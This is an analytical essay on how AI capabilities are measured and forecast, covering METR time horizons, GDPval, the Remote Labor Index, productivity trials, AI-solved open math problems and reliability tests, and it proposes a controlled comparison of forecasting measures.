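Measurements of AI's abilities become less reliable as AI improves, because the tests include few long tasks and the time people need for them is uncertain. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) expanded the collection to 228 tasks, 31 of which take eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of those 31. A statistical note by METR (2026) estimates that 80 percent of researchers' guesses fall within a factor of four of the true length. A task estimated at eight hours could therefore take two hours or 32.

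Errors in estimating task length inflate the horizons of the strongest systems, because a task is more likely to be among the longest if someone overestimated its length. METR's rough correction would cut these systems' 50-percent horizons by about 30 percent, but the right cut could be anywhere from zero to 60 percent.

The 50 percent horizon also depends on the shape of the fitted curve. When METR altered Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, the horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better. Opus 4.6 had sometimes failed very easy tasks, which made the curve shallower. Without those failures, the curve was steeper and crossed 50 percent at a shorter task length. In a separate check, METR left out the tasks it had made public, and the horizon fell to 7 hours 11 minutes.

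In May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives the model's horizon as at least 16 hours.

Equal proportional increases in an AI system's time horizon may not mean equal progress, even well inside the measured range. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data on 26 AI systems. For these systems, tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult than tasks that take 2 minutes. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both increases are tenfold. Nguyen and Fithian also see no reason to assume that tasks longer than the current maximum of about 30 hours will get steadily harder for AI.

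The trend in time horizons is more reliable than any single point on it. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that allowing for uncertainty in the human times changed the doubling time by less than 10 percent. A systematic error as large as the usual differences between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but if horizons double every four months, that is only about five months of progress. Kwa and his colleagues (2025) similarly trusted the slope more than any one system's horizon, because a set of tasks that happens to be too easy will inflate every system's horizon.

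### What the trend predicted

Kwa and colleagues found that horizons had doubled about every seven months from 2019 to early 2025. On the larger set of tasks, the doubling time since 2023 was about 131 days, a little over four months, so a forecaster had to decide which trend to extend.

In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who now works at METR, forecast the time horizon AI would reach by the end of the year. According to Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, the long-run trend pointed to slightly less than 20 hours. Cotra raised this to 24 hours in case progress had sped up, and gave an 80 percent chance that the result would be below about 40 hours. Within weeks, Opus 4.6 had a measured horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

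METR published new estimates in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks AI can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. Cotra misjudged the rate of progress. A working week is about 40 hours, the top of the range Cotra thought likely, though METR had by then added longer tasks, so its estimate and Cotra's forecast are not strictly comparable.

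The November tests also included work that a computer can't easily score. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Much of developers' recent progress has come from training models on problems whose answers a computer can check, so a test made only of such problems covers the work where AI is likely to improve fastest.

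### GDPval

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers a much wider range of office work than METR's tasks, most of which are for programmers. It includes 44 occupations, such as lawyers, nurses and mechanical engineers, from the nine sectors that contribute most to American economic output. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote tasks based on their own work and supplied a finished version of each, such as a legal brief or a care plan. A typical task took them about seven hours.

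Other professionals in the same occupation then compared the model's version with the human one, without knowing which was which, and chose the better one or called it a tie. OpenAI's main measure is the share of comparisons in which the model won or tied. In the first results, from autumn 2025, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 scored highest, at 47.6 percent. OpenAI reported 70.9 percent for its own GPT-5.2 that December and 83 percent for GPT-5.4 in March 2026.

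A score of 83 percent is most useful for working out whether it is worth letting the model try first. It doesn't mean that the model is usually better than the professional, since a model that tied every comparison would score 100 percent. It also doesn't mean that the model can do 83 percent of anyone's job.

Suppose a professional checks the model's version and does the job from scratch if it is not good enough. If checking takes 1.5 hours (an invented figure) and the job takes seven, the expected time is

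1.5 + (1 − *w*) × 7 hours,

where *w* is the share of the model's versions that are good enough. At 47.6 percent this comes to about 5.2 hours, a saving of roughly a quarter. At 83 percent it is 2.7 hours. The model saves time whenever *w* is above about 21 percent, so it can be worth using long before it matches a professional. The calculation assumes that the checker notices every bad version, which is optimistic.

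### The Remote Labor Index

Results from another test, published a few weeks after GDPval's, looked far less impressive. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) collected 240 projects that freelancers had done in fields such as video animation, architecture, game development and data analysis. The average project had taken about 29 hours and cost more than $600, though half cost $200 or less.

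The AI system received the client's brief and files. People compared its work with the freelancer's and judged whether a reasonable client would accept it as a finished job. The best system, an agent called Manus, had its work judged acceptable on six of the 240 projects, or 2.5 percent. Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released that November, later reached 3.75 percent.

One reason for the gap is project length. A 29-hour project is about as long as four GDPval tasks. If a model does each task-sized piece acceptably 47.6 percent of the time, and the pieces are independent, it will do all four acceptably only about 5 percent of the time. The two results from autumn 2025 could come from the same level of ability.

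But length can't be the whole explanation. By the same arithmetic, a model at GPT-5.2's level would finish about a quarter of the projects, but Opus 4.5, a strong model from the same few weeks, finished fewer than one in 25. The type of work is probably the other main reason. GDPval consists largely of documents, spreadsheets and presentations, while many of the freelance projects needed video, sound or three-dimensional models. AI systems often delivered these incomplete or in files that would not open. Neither test was wrong about AI in 2025, but either one alone would have given a poor idea of it.

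AI has improved so much since then that a score of 3.75 percent is a poor guide to the models of late 2026. But a similar gap between tidy tasks and real projects remained in November. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) used data from OpenAI and Google on the length of tasks their models could complete inside the companies with 80 percent success. The task lengths extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 times longer than OpenAI's figure and 41 times longer than Google's. Naam did not have METR measurements for these models, so he had to convert their scores on a different index, and part of the gap may come from the conversion. Even if the true ratios were a quarter as large, a forecaster who applied METR's chart directly to research work would be badly wrong about when AI could do it.

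### Experiments with people at work

Another approach is to time people working with and without AI. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, did this for METR with 16 programmers and 246 tasks, choosing at random which tasks allowed AI. The programmers worked on large, established projects they had known for five years on average.

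In METR's 2025 randomized trial, experienced open-source developers expected AI to cut their time on tasks by 24 percent. Afterwards they thought it had cut their time by 20 percent, but AI had increased it by 19 percent. For a job that takes two hours without AI, that means expecting to need 91 minutes and taking 143. The result is a reason to distrust forecasts that rely on workers' own impressions of how much AI helps them.

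Other experiments found large gains. In *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023), programmers raced to write a small web server, and those with GitHub Copilot, an AI tool that suggests code, finished about 56 percent faster. The economists Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied some 5,000 customer-support workers and found that an AI assistant raised the number of problems solved per hour by about 14 percent. The gain was about a third for beginners and close to nothing for the most experienced workers.

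These results are easier to reconcile if we ask whom the AI is helping. The web server was a new, self-contained job, so no programmer started with special knowledge of it. Becker's programmers knew their projects very well and worked to high standards that the AI tool had no information about. Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as a project's own maintainers to fix the same problems. AI agents solved those problems as often as the contractors' times would predict, but less often than the maintainers' times would predict. A two-hour time horizon therefore means two hours of work for a newcomer, which might take only a few minutes for the person whose job AI is supposed to take over.

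METR began a follow-up in August 2025 and reported on it in February 2026. Ten programmers from the first study now took an estimated 18 percent less time with AI, though the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 38 percent less to 9 percent more. The estimate for 47 new recruits was 4 percent less time.

METR thought these figures probably understated the benefit, because some programmers would no longer take part if they had to do half their tasks without AI, and others held back the tasks on which they most wanted to use it. This reluctance is good evidence that programmers have adopted AI but weaker evidence that it makes them faster, since the programmers in the first study also liked a tool that was slowing them down. The spread of AI had made the experiment hard to run, so later trials of this kind may be less informative about the newest models than early trials were about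 the models of their time.

### What human tasks can forecast

Comparing AI with human work makes sense for an employer deciding whether AI can take over a task that somebody does now, much as comparing disk drives by capacity made sense for minicomputer makers in 1981. The comparison is not enough to forecast what will happen to a whole occupation, because the tested tasks may be a small part of the job, as in radiology.

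Measuring tasks by how long they take people also lets researchers compare systems whose abilities are too far apart for one ordinary benchmark. GPT-2, from 2019, had a time horizon of two seconds, and it would score zero on a test hard enough for today's models. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) calls human time a "common currency" for very different tasks. A manager can also picture a week's work more easily than a benchmark score of 83 percent.

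The designers of these tests are generally more careful about the numbers than the people who quote them. METR says an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean that AI can automate every job, because its tasks are mostly about software, most jobs involve other people and goals that a computer can't score, and the comparison is with a newcomer. METR (2026) adds that most projects lasting months require collaboration, and none of its tasks do. Mazeika and colleagues similarly left out freelance work that depends on talking with the client, such as tutoring.

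Transformer's *Against the METR graph* criticizes METR for using contrived tasks and for timing a small, unrepresentative group of people. Kwa and colleagues had already tested the first objection by rating their tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, such as whether the situation changes during the work. AI did worse on the messier tasks but improved at about the same rate on messier and cleaner ones. Contrived tasks are therefore a strong objection to treating a time horizon as a measure of what AI can do in real jobs today, but a much weaker one to using the rate of improvement to forecast. AI may still improve more slowly on the messiest work, which METR's tasks did not include.

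A model that ties with professionals on GDPval may still be a long way from wide use. Kodak's 1986 sensor matched film in an ordinary print long before digital cameras sold widely. A GDPval score doesn't measure whether offices have the data, permissions and habits to use the model.

Using a professional standard can make a forecaster too pessimistic. Kodak's executives, for example, compared electronic cameras' pictures with much sharper ones than most people were taking. GDPval compares AI with specialists who have 14 years' experience, but many people who ask a chatbot about a lease would otherwise have asked nobody. For them the relevant standard is lower, and AI probably met it earlier.

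GDPval and the Remote Labor Index draw their tasks from work that people already do for pay, so they leave out whatever becomes worth doing only once AI makes it easy. Changing the pass mark can't fix this gap. Suppose someone in 1978 had tested an Apple II on tasks sampled from 44 occupations. The list would have included drawing up a budget, but probably not redoing it twenty times in an afternoon to see what happens if sales fall, because that was too much work to ask of anyone by hand. VisiCalc made it easy, and managers bought computers to do it.

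## Measuring what comparisons with human work leave out

Researchers have several ways to look for what samples of existing paid work miss about AI. They can ask which work people do only because AI makes it easy, and record what a result costs and how many copies of a system worked on it. They can also count discoveries, test whether a system is right every time, and estimate its general abilities. These measures have weaknesses too, and a forecaster has to judge which ones will matter before anyone knows.

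### Work that nobody would otherwise have done

The direct method is to ask users. In August 2025 Anthropic surveyed 132 of its own engineers and researchers about Claude, its AI model. In *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic*, Anthropic (2025) reports that they used Claude in 59 percent of their daily work on average. They estimated that nobody would have done 27 percent of that Claude-assisted work without it, which would make roughly 16 percent of all their work new. Examples included interactive data dashboards, extra documentation, and exploratory projects that would not have been worth doing by hand. A test such as GDPval would include hardly any of this work.

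The 27 percent is a rough figure. Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey* asked people to choose from bands of 20 percentage points, starting at 0 to 20. If Anthropic averaged the middles of the bands, someone whose answer was zero counted as 10 percent. People also had to guess what would have happened without Claude, and the programmers in METR's first trial misjudged how much time AI had saved them even on tasks they had just finished.

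Usage logs don't depend on users' memory. Anthropic found that 8.6 percent of tasks in Claude Code, its programming tool, fixed "papercuts", minor annoyances that engineers usually leave for later. But logs don't show what people would have done without AI. For the fourth of its economic reports, Anthropic had Claude describe a sample of conversations by complexity, skill level, purpose, autonomy and success, none of which identifies new work. A researcher could combine logs with surveys by choosing logged tasks at random and asking the user, the same day, whether anyone would have done the task without AI.

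The main objection is that people may have left this work undone because it wasn't worth much. A dashboard that nobody would have built by hand might save its owner five minutes a month, or it might change how a whole team makes decisions, but the survey counts both as work. Asking people how much they would pay to keep the result would help distinguish the two cases.

Surveys of use also find a new use only after somebody has invented it. They can still help a forecaster if some users are ahead of the rest, as Anthropic's staff probably are. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) draws on 66 interviews about AI at 58 companies that use Claude. Interviewees said the most valuable uses often involved reorganising roles and workplaces around AI, much as factory owners had to change their layouts to get the full benefit of electric power. They also described few layoffs but less hiring. The sample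 did not include companies that had tried AI and given it up, so the interviews can't show how often reorganising fails.

### Price, speed and copies

In Adner's model, buyers switch to the cheaper product once it is good enough. The corresponding measure for AI is the price of reaching a fixed standard. A researcher chooses the standard, such as a correct proof, and every few months finds the cheapest system that meets it.

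OpenAI's work in mathematics gives an idea of such a price. On 6 October 2026 the company released papers on 372 open problems, after posing about 4,000 to an unreleased model. According to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026), OpenAI said almost every paper came from a single agent working from a single prompt. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, estimate very roughly that each result cost between $100 and $1,000 in computing.

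The failed attempts cost money too, so

cost per success = cost per attempt ÷ share of attempts that succeed.

If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, 372 results from 4,000 attempts cost about $1,100 to $11,000 each. OpenAI counts only 63 percent of the results as full solutions, so each full solution costs between $1,700 and $17,000. The range is wide, but a forecaster who repeated the estimate the same way every few months could still see how fast the price was falling.

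OpenAI used about 10,000 agents working for 88 hours to solve the problem about fluid flow in September, Live Science reported. One agent working without a break would need about a century to put in the same 880,000 hours. A time horizon rates a system on one task at a time, so it doesn't capture what thousands of copies can do in four days. One of the Anthropic researchers interviewed in 2025 said that people tend to picture a very capable model as "a single instance, like getting a faster car", when it is more like having a million horses to try out different ideas.

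But people can't use more copies than they can check. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that by August 2026 AI agents working alongside staff put in six hours for every hour the staff worked. Even non-technical employees would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents wrote. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, reports that 80 percent of delays in Claude sessions came from agents waiting for a person.

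Suppose an agent takes three hours over a task and a person takes 20 minutes to check the result. (These figures are invented.) One person can check the work of nine agents, and together they finish three tasks an hour. If a new model does the same task in 18 minutes, even one agent works faster than the person can check, so they still finish three tasks an hour. In this example, once the person is checking full time, using faster agents or more of them doesn't increase output.

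Extra copies of an AI are worth much more when a computer checks their work. About 42 percent of OpenAI's October results came with a complete proof for Lean, a program that checks each step. A forecaster who relies on the number of copies should therefore also ask how long it takes to check one copy's output, since that time differs greatly between a proof and a marketing plan, for example. As agents spread through Anthropic, its staff produced more code per person and closed more sales per representative. Wilmers and colleagues found that individual employees' output rose as they adopted newer tools. But employees chose when to adopt them, so some of the rise may reflect which employees were keen and when, rather than the tools' effect.

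### Counting results nobody had

The author of a benchmark question usually already knows the answer. Open problems let researchers test whether a system can find something new. In April 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel said that language models had memorised nearly every known fact but, as far as he knew, had not made "a single new discovery".

Twenty months later, djbinder ranked open problems in mathematics by how often papers mention them and checked the top 100. Mathematicians and AI systems had resolved 32 of them in the previous six months, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025. The earlier record for a full year was four. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade, so AI had not simply been good at finding exceptions to conjectures. Counterexamples made up 21 percent of the results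 in OpenAI's October release.

Measuring AI by the open math problems it solves requires a list made beforehand, because otherwise a company can announce its successes and leave out its failures. In August 2026 Understanding AI guessed that OpenAI had solved at most 1 to 5 percent of the conjectures it had tried with its Astra model. Understanding AI recommended a set of 50 open problems published by Epoch AI, of which AI had solved three at the time. ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026) is a longer list. Language models ranked its problems by importance, and each edition stays fixed. In the 6 October edition, 238 problems were fully open and 243 were open but partly solved, so any forecast about such a list has to specify whether solving a special case counts.

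The date a problem is marked solved can also mislead. A website tracks the hundreds of open questions that the mathematician Paul Erdős left. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that 111 of them changed from "open" to "solved" between the start of 2024 and August 2025, though some had been solved years earlier. AI tools then helped move about 100 more to "solved", and Scientific American describes most of that help as a kind of literature search. Finding a forgotten proof is useful, but it is weak evidence that a system can write a new one.

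Past rates of progress were a poor guide to future ones. METR's *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 2026) looked at five older lists of problems and found three that AI had helped to solve that year, which it called weak evidence of a speed-up. It found no acceleration in methods for multiplying large matrices, where the exponent used to measure progress had fallen by only 0.0024 since 2010, to about 2.371. In October, OpenAI published a method that lowered the exponent to 2.25, an improvement about fifty times as large as the total over the previous sixteen years. A forecast made in August by extending the trend would have greatly underestimated this improvement.

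The main objection to counting new results is that a result may be new but not very useful. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson writes that he knows of no direct practical implications of OpenAI's 372 results. He adds that judging them by direct uses misses how mathematics progresses, because people who understood the new ideas could use them for other things, some of them practical. That seems right, but those later uses would take years to observe, so in the meantime the count is a poor forecast of economic effects.

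Computer security shows the same gap over a shorter period. The maintainers of cURL, a widely used program for transferring data, disclosed nine security flaws in 2025 and 36 in the first half of 2026. At least 15 of the 36 were found by AI or by firms that work on AI security. Across all software, METR quotes the security firm Vulncheck as finding 45 percent more flaws in the first half of 2026 than in the previous six months, but only 10 percent more flaws that attackers were known to be exploiting. Attackers may start exploiting a flaw months or years after it is found, so the second figure may still catch up.

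Lists of open problems also run out. The mathematician Terence Tao, quoted by Willison (2026), warns that AI is mining good open problems "in a non-renewable fashion". At the recent pace, the 68 problems left in djbinder's top 100 would last about thirteen months. They will probably last longer because the hardest ones tend to remain, in which case the count of solved problems will rise more slowly even if AI keeps improving.

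### Right every time

An AI system that can solve a famous problem may still misread a shop sign. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 544 questions that most people find easy. One asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families of four. Each family has one original question and three versions with different wording, objects or layout (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*).

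The five best of 18 models answered 96 to 98 percent of the questions correctly on a single try. When Kelly and colleagues required a model to answer every version of a question correctly on repeated tries, the same five averaged 85.8 percent. The best, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 92.4 percent.

Some of that fall is arithmetic. A model that gets 97 percent of answers right, with its mistakes scattered at random, will get four in a row right only about 89 percent of the time (0.97⁴). Forecasters have more use for knowing where the mistakes occur, because people can plan around a predictable weakness. Here 73 percent of the wrong answers came from questions about images, and letting the models reason for longer helped much less on those than on text. An insurer could therefore reasonably use such a model on written claims before using it on photographs of damaged cars.

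The main objection is to how Kelly and colleagues chose the questions. They kept an original question only if at least one of five older models, such as GPT-5.5, had got it wrong in four tries. They also wanted failures that would look absurd to people. Models fail questions chosen this way more often than easy questions in general, so 85.8 percent is not an estimate of how often a model can do simple office work consistently. The exam is better suited to comparing models, though it may be harder on those that share the five older models' weaknesses.

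Most people can answer the exam's questions, but they may not answer them correctly every time. An employer choosing between a model and a clerk needs to know how consistent the clerk is. Measuring reliability therefore adds to the comparison with people more than it replaces it. METR's 80 percent time horizon already partly measures reliability.

### Abilities instead of tasks

A system's score on a list of tasks depends on who wrote the list. In *AI Evaluation*, the written version of a 2014 lecture, Hernández-Orallo (2016) proposes a way around this problem. He argues that a specialised system can be tested on its own task, but a general system needs tests of its abilities, including what it can learn to do. He suggests that when IBM's Deep Blue beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov, we could say that the research team won rather than the machine.

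He considered adapting intelligence tests made for people or animals. That would bring back the old measure, since an item that is hard for a person may be easy for a machine. He also suggested working out an item's difficulty from the theory of computation. For example, a very short program can produce the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8, and a sequence that needs a longer program is harder for any test-taker to continue. A researcher can then generate as many new items as needed at each level of difficulty.

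Current versions mostly use *item response theory*, a statistical method from educational testing that estimates the ability of each system and the difficulty of each question from the same set of results. In its simplest form,

odds of success = e^(ability − difficulty).

A system with an ability of 2 has odds of about 2.7 to 1, or a 73 percent chance, of correctly answering a question with a difficulty of 1. A forecaster with separate ability estimates for, say, reading images and doing arithmetic could predict how a system will do on an invoice photograph that nobody has tested it on. Separate estimates would also show a weakness in vision that a strong arithmetic score can hide in an average.

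Costa (2026) reports in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation used this method in May 2026 to assess DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model. The center fixed the tools and the amount of computing that systems could use, and also measured cost. Hernández-Orallo and others have since proposed profiles of what systems tend to do as well as what they can do.

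Costa cites simulations in which the estimates behind these profiles became unstable when there were few systems or the systems were very similar, and leading models are few and often closely related. The difficulty estimates also come from questions that somebody picked, so the method reduces the dependence on one list without removing it. Ability profiles also don't measure what people want from a technology, so a profile of the personal computer would not have shown that managers wanted spreadsheets.

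### What the forecasting record contains

Costa set out to forecast AI milestones from computing power and test results, but found that the public data wouldn't support a forecast and wrote an audit explaining why instead. The audit covers 62 AI systems up to 12 August 2026. Costa had estimates of the computing used in training for 43 of them and time horizons for 26, but both for only seven.

All 35 systems whose developers had published the model itself had an estimate of training compute, but none had a time horizon. Of the 27 closed systems, 19 had no compute estimate, including every closed system in the sample released in 2026. Any curve of time horizon against training compute therefore relies on a few older systems from companies that happened to disclose more.

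Tests also change. METR replaced its first set of tasks with a larger one, and seven systems in the audit had results on both. For those seven, each doubling on the old set corresponded to about 1.2 doublings on the new one. An eightfold rise on the old set would look like a rise of about twelvefold on the new one, and a forecaster who joined the two series without adjustment would mistake part of that rise for faster progress. With only seven systems, the 1.2 figure is uncertain and could plausibly be anywhere from just over 1 to about 1.4. Costa estimates that detecting a 10 percent difference would take about 31 systems measured on both sets.

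Of the 71 test results, experiments and similar figures in the audit, 52 came from METR's time-horizon work. Costa calculates the effective number of sources by dividing one by the sum of the squares of each source's share. The result is 1.85, so the evidence is as concentrated as if it came from fewer than two equal sources, although at least 16 appear in the audit. If METR's tasks happen to suit AI systems unusually well, nearly three-quarters of the evidence is biased in AI's favor. Costa does not blame METR, which documents its limitations carefully.

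The audit is limited too, because Costa selected the 62 systems and doesn't present them as a census, so the percentages describe only that sample. A forecaster who extends a trend over time doesn't need to know the computing power behind each system, but the change of test and the reliance on one organisation would affect that forecast just as much.

### Choosing a measure beforehand

Gans and Danneels complained about disruption that the decisive attribute is easy to name only after a technology has succeeded, and the same complaint applies to everything above. Nearly every technology that Sood and Tellis studied had some new strength, so a forecaster who looks for one will nearly always find it.

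Testing more measures makes it more likely that one will forecast better than the incumbent measure by luck. Suppose a researcher tests five useless measures, and each has an independent one-in-five chance of doing so. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67 percent. If the researcher reports only the measure that did best, readers will think that a better measure exists.

People sometimes name the right attribute early. Patel picked out new discoveries in April 2025, when he knew of none made by AI. But counting discoveries would not have helped anyone forecast, because extrapolating from zeros gives only more zeros. The steep rise in FrontierMath scores by the end of 2025 gave a much better warning of what happened in 2026. FrontierMath was an ordinary test of difficulty with known answers, so it was more useful for forecasting even though discoveries were closer to what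 people cared about.

The argument alone is not enough reason to replace the existing measures. It would be fairer to make forecasts with both kinds of measure and later check which were more accurate.

### A side-by-side test

Such a test could work as follows:

1. An organiser chooses an outcome that matters in its own right, such as how many companies use a system for some job, and a date on which to check it.
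2. The organiser assigns forecasters by lottery to different evidence. Some see only the incumbent measure, some see only one of the others, and some see only the past trend in the outcome.
3. Every forecaster registers two forecasts, one for the measure itself and one for the outcome.
4. On the date, the organiser scores all of them and publishes the results, including those of the measures that did badly.

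Without the lottery, the better forecasters might all choose the same measure. The forecasts also need enough detail to be scored. Costa's list of what a forecast should specify includes the exact version of the test, the tools and computing allowed, how to link the results if the test changes, and how much the sources depend on one another.

Forecasting both the measure and the outcome helps tell the errors apart. If the measure ends up far from its forecast, the forecaster made a wrong-rate error. If the measure matches its forecast but the outcome doesn't, the problem is something else, perhaps the measure or how fast people adopted the technology.

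GPT-6.2 Astra is a good example because the evidence about it is mixed. METR found that an earlier version, GPT-6 Astra, could finish tasks that take a person about a working week. Yet GPT-6.2 Astra, the best model on Humanity's First Exam, was still inconsistent on 7.6 percent of the families, and images cause most of the errors across models. So the organiser might recruit 60 companies that handle many photographs or scanned forms. The question would be whether, on 1 December 2027, at least half of them let GPT-6.2 Astra or a successor act on these images without a person checking each one.

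The current figures in the table are real. The chances given for the outcome, and the forecast for the exam, are invented.

| | Forecaster who sees time horizons | Forecaster who sees the exam |
|---|---|---|
| Measure now | About 40 hours (GPT-6 Astra) | 92.4% |
| Forecast of the measure, December 2027 | 400 hours | 97% |
| Chance that half the companies stop checking | 65% | 20% |
| Brier penalty if they do | 0.12 | 0.64 |
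| Brier penalty if they don't | 0.42 | 0.04 |

The 400-hour figure comes from extending METR's recent trend, in which the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, or grows about tenfold in a year. METR may well have no tasks that long by then, so the forecast should specify in advance how to link the old tasks to any new ones.

Suppose the horizon reaches 400 hours and most of the companies are still checking every image. The first forecaster got the rate right but relied on a measure that did not determine whether the companies would stop checking. To find out whether this was a wrong-measure error or an adoption error, the organiser should also test the model on a sample of the companies' own images. If the model reads them as accurately as the companies' staff do and the companies check anyway, perhaps because their insurers insist, then a better measure of the model's ability would not have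 improved the forecast.

One question is weak evidence, since either forecaster could be lucky. Suppose the better measure lowers the average Brier penalty by 0.05, and the difference between the two forecasters' penalties has a standard deviation of 0.3 across questions. For the average gap to be twice its standard error, the organiser needs (2 × 0.3 ÷ 0.05)² = 144 questions. The questions would have to cover different technologies as well as different uses of AI, because a single jump in AI ability would change many of the answers together. Some should be about products that look likely to fail, because otherwise the more optimistic measure will have an advantage.

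That is a lot of work, and most of the answers would take a year or more to arrive. An organiser could start sooner with mathematics, because the fixed ProofAtlas list already exists and new solutions arrive every few weeks. But a test on mathematics alone would only show which measure best predicts further results there, and Humanity's First Exam shows that the same system can be excellent at mathematics and unreliable at reading a sign.
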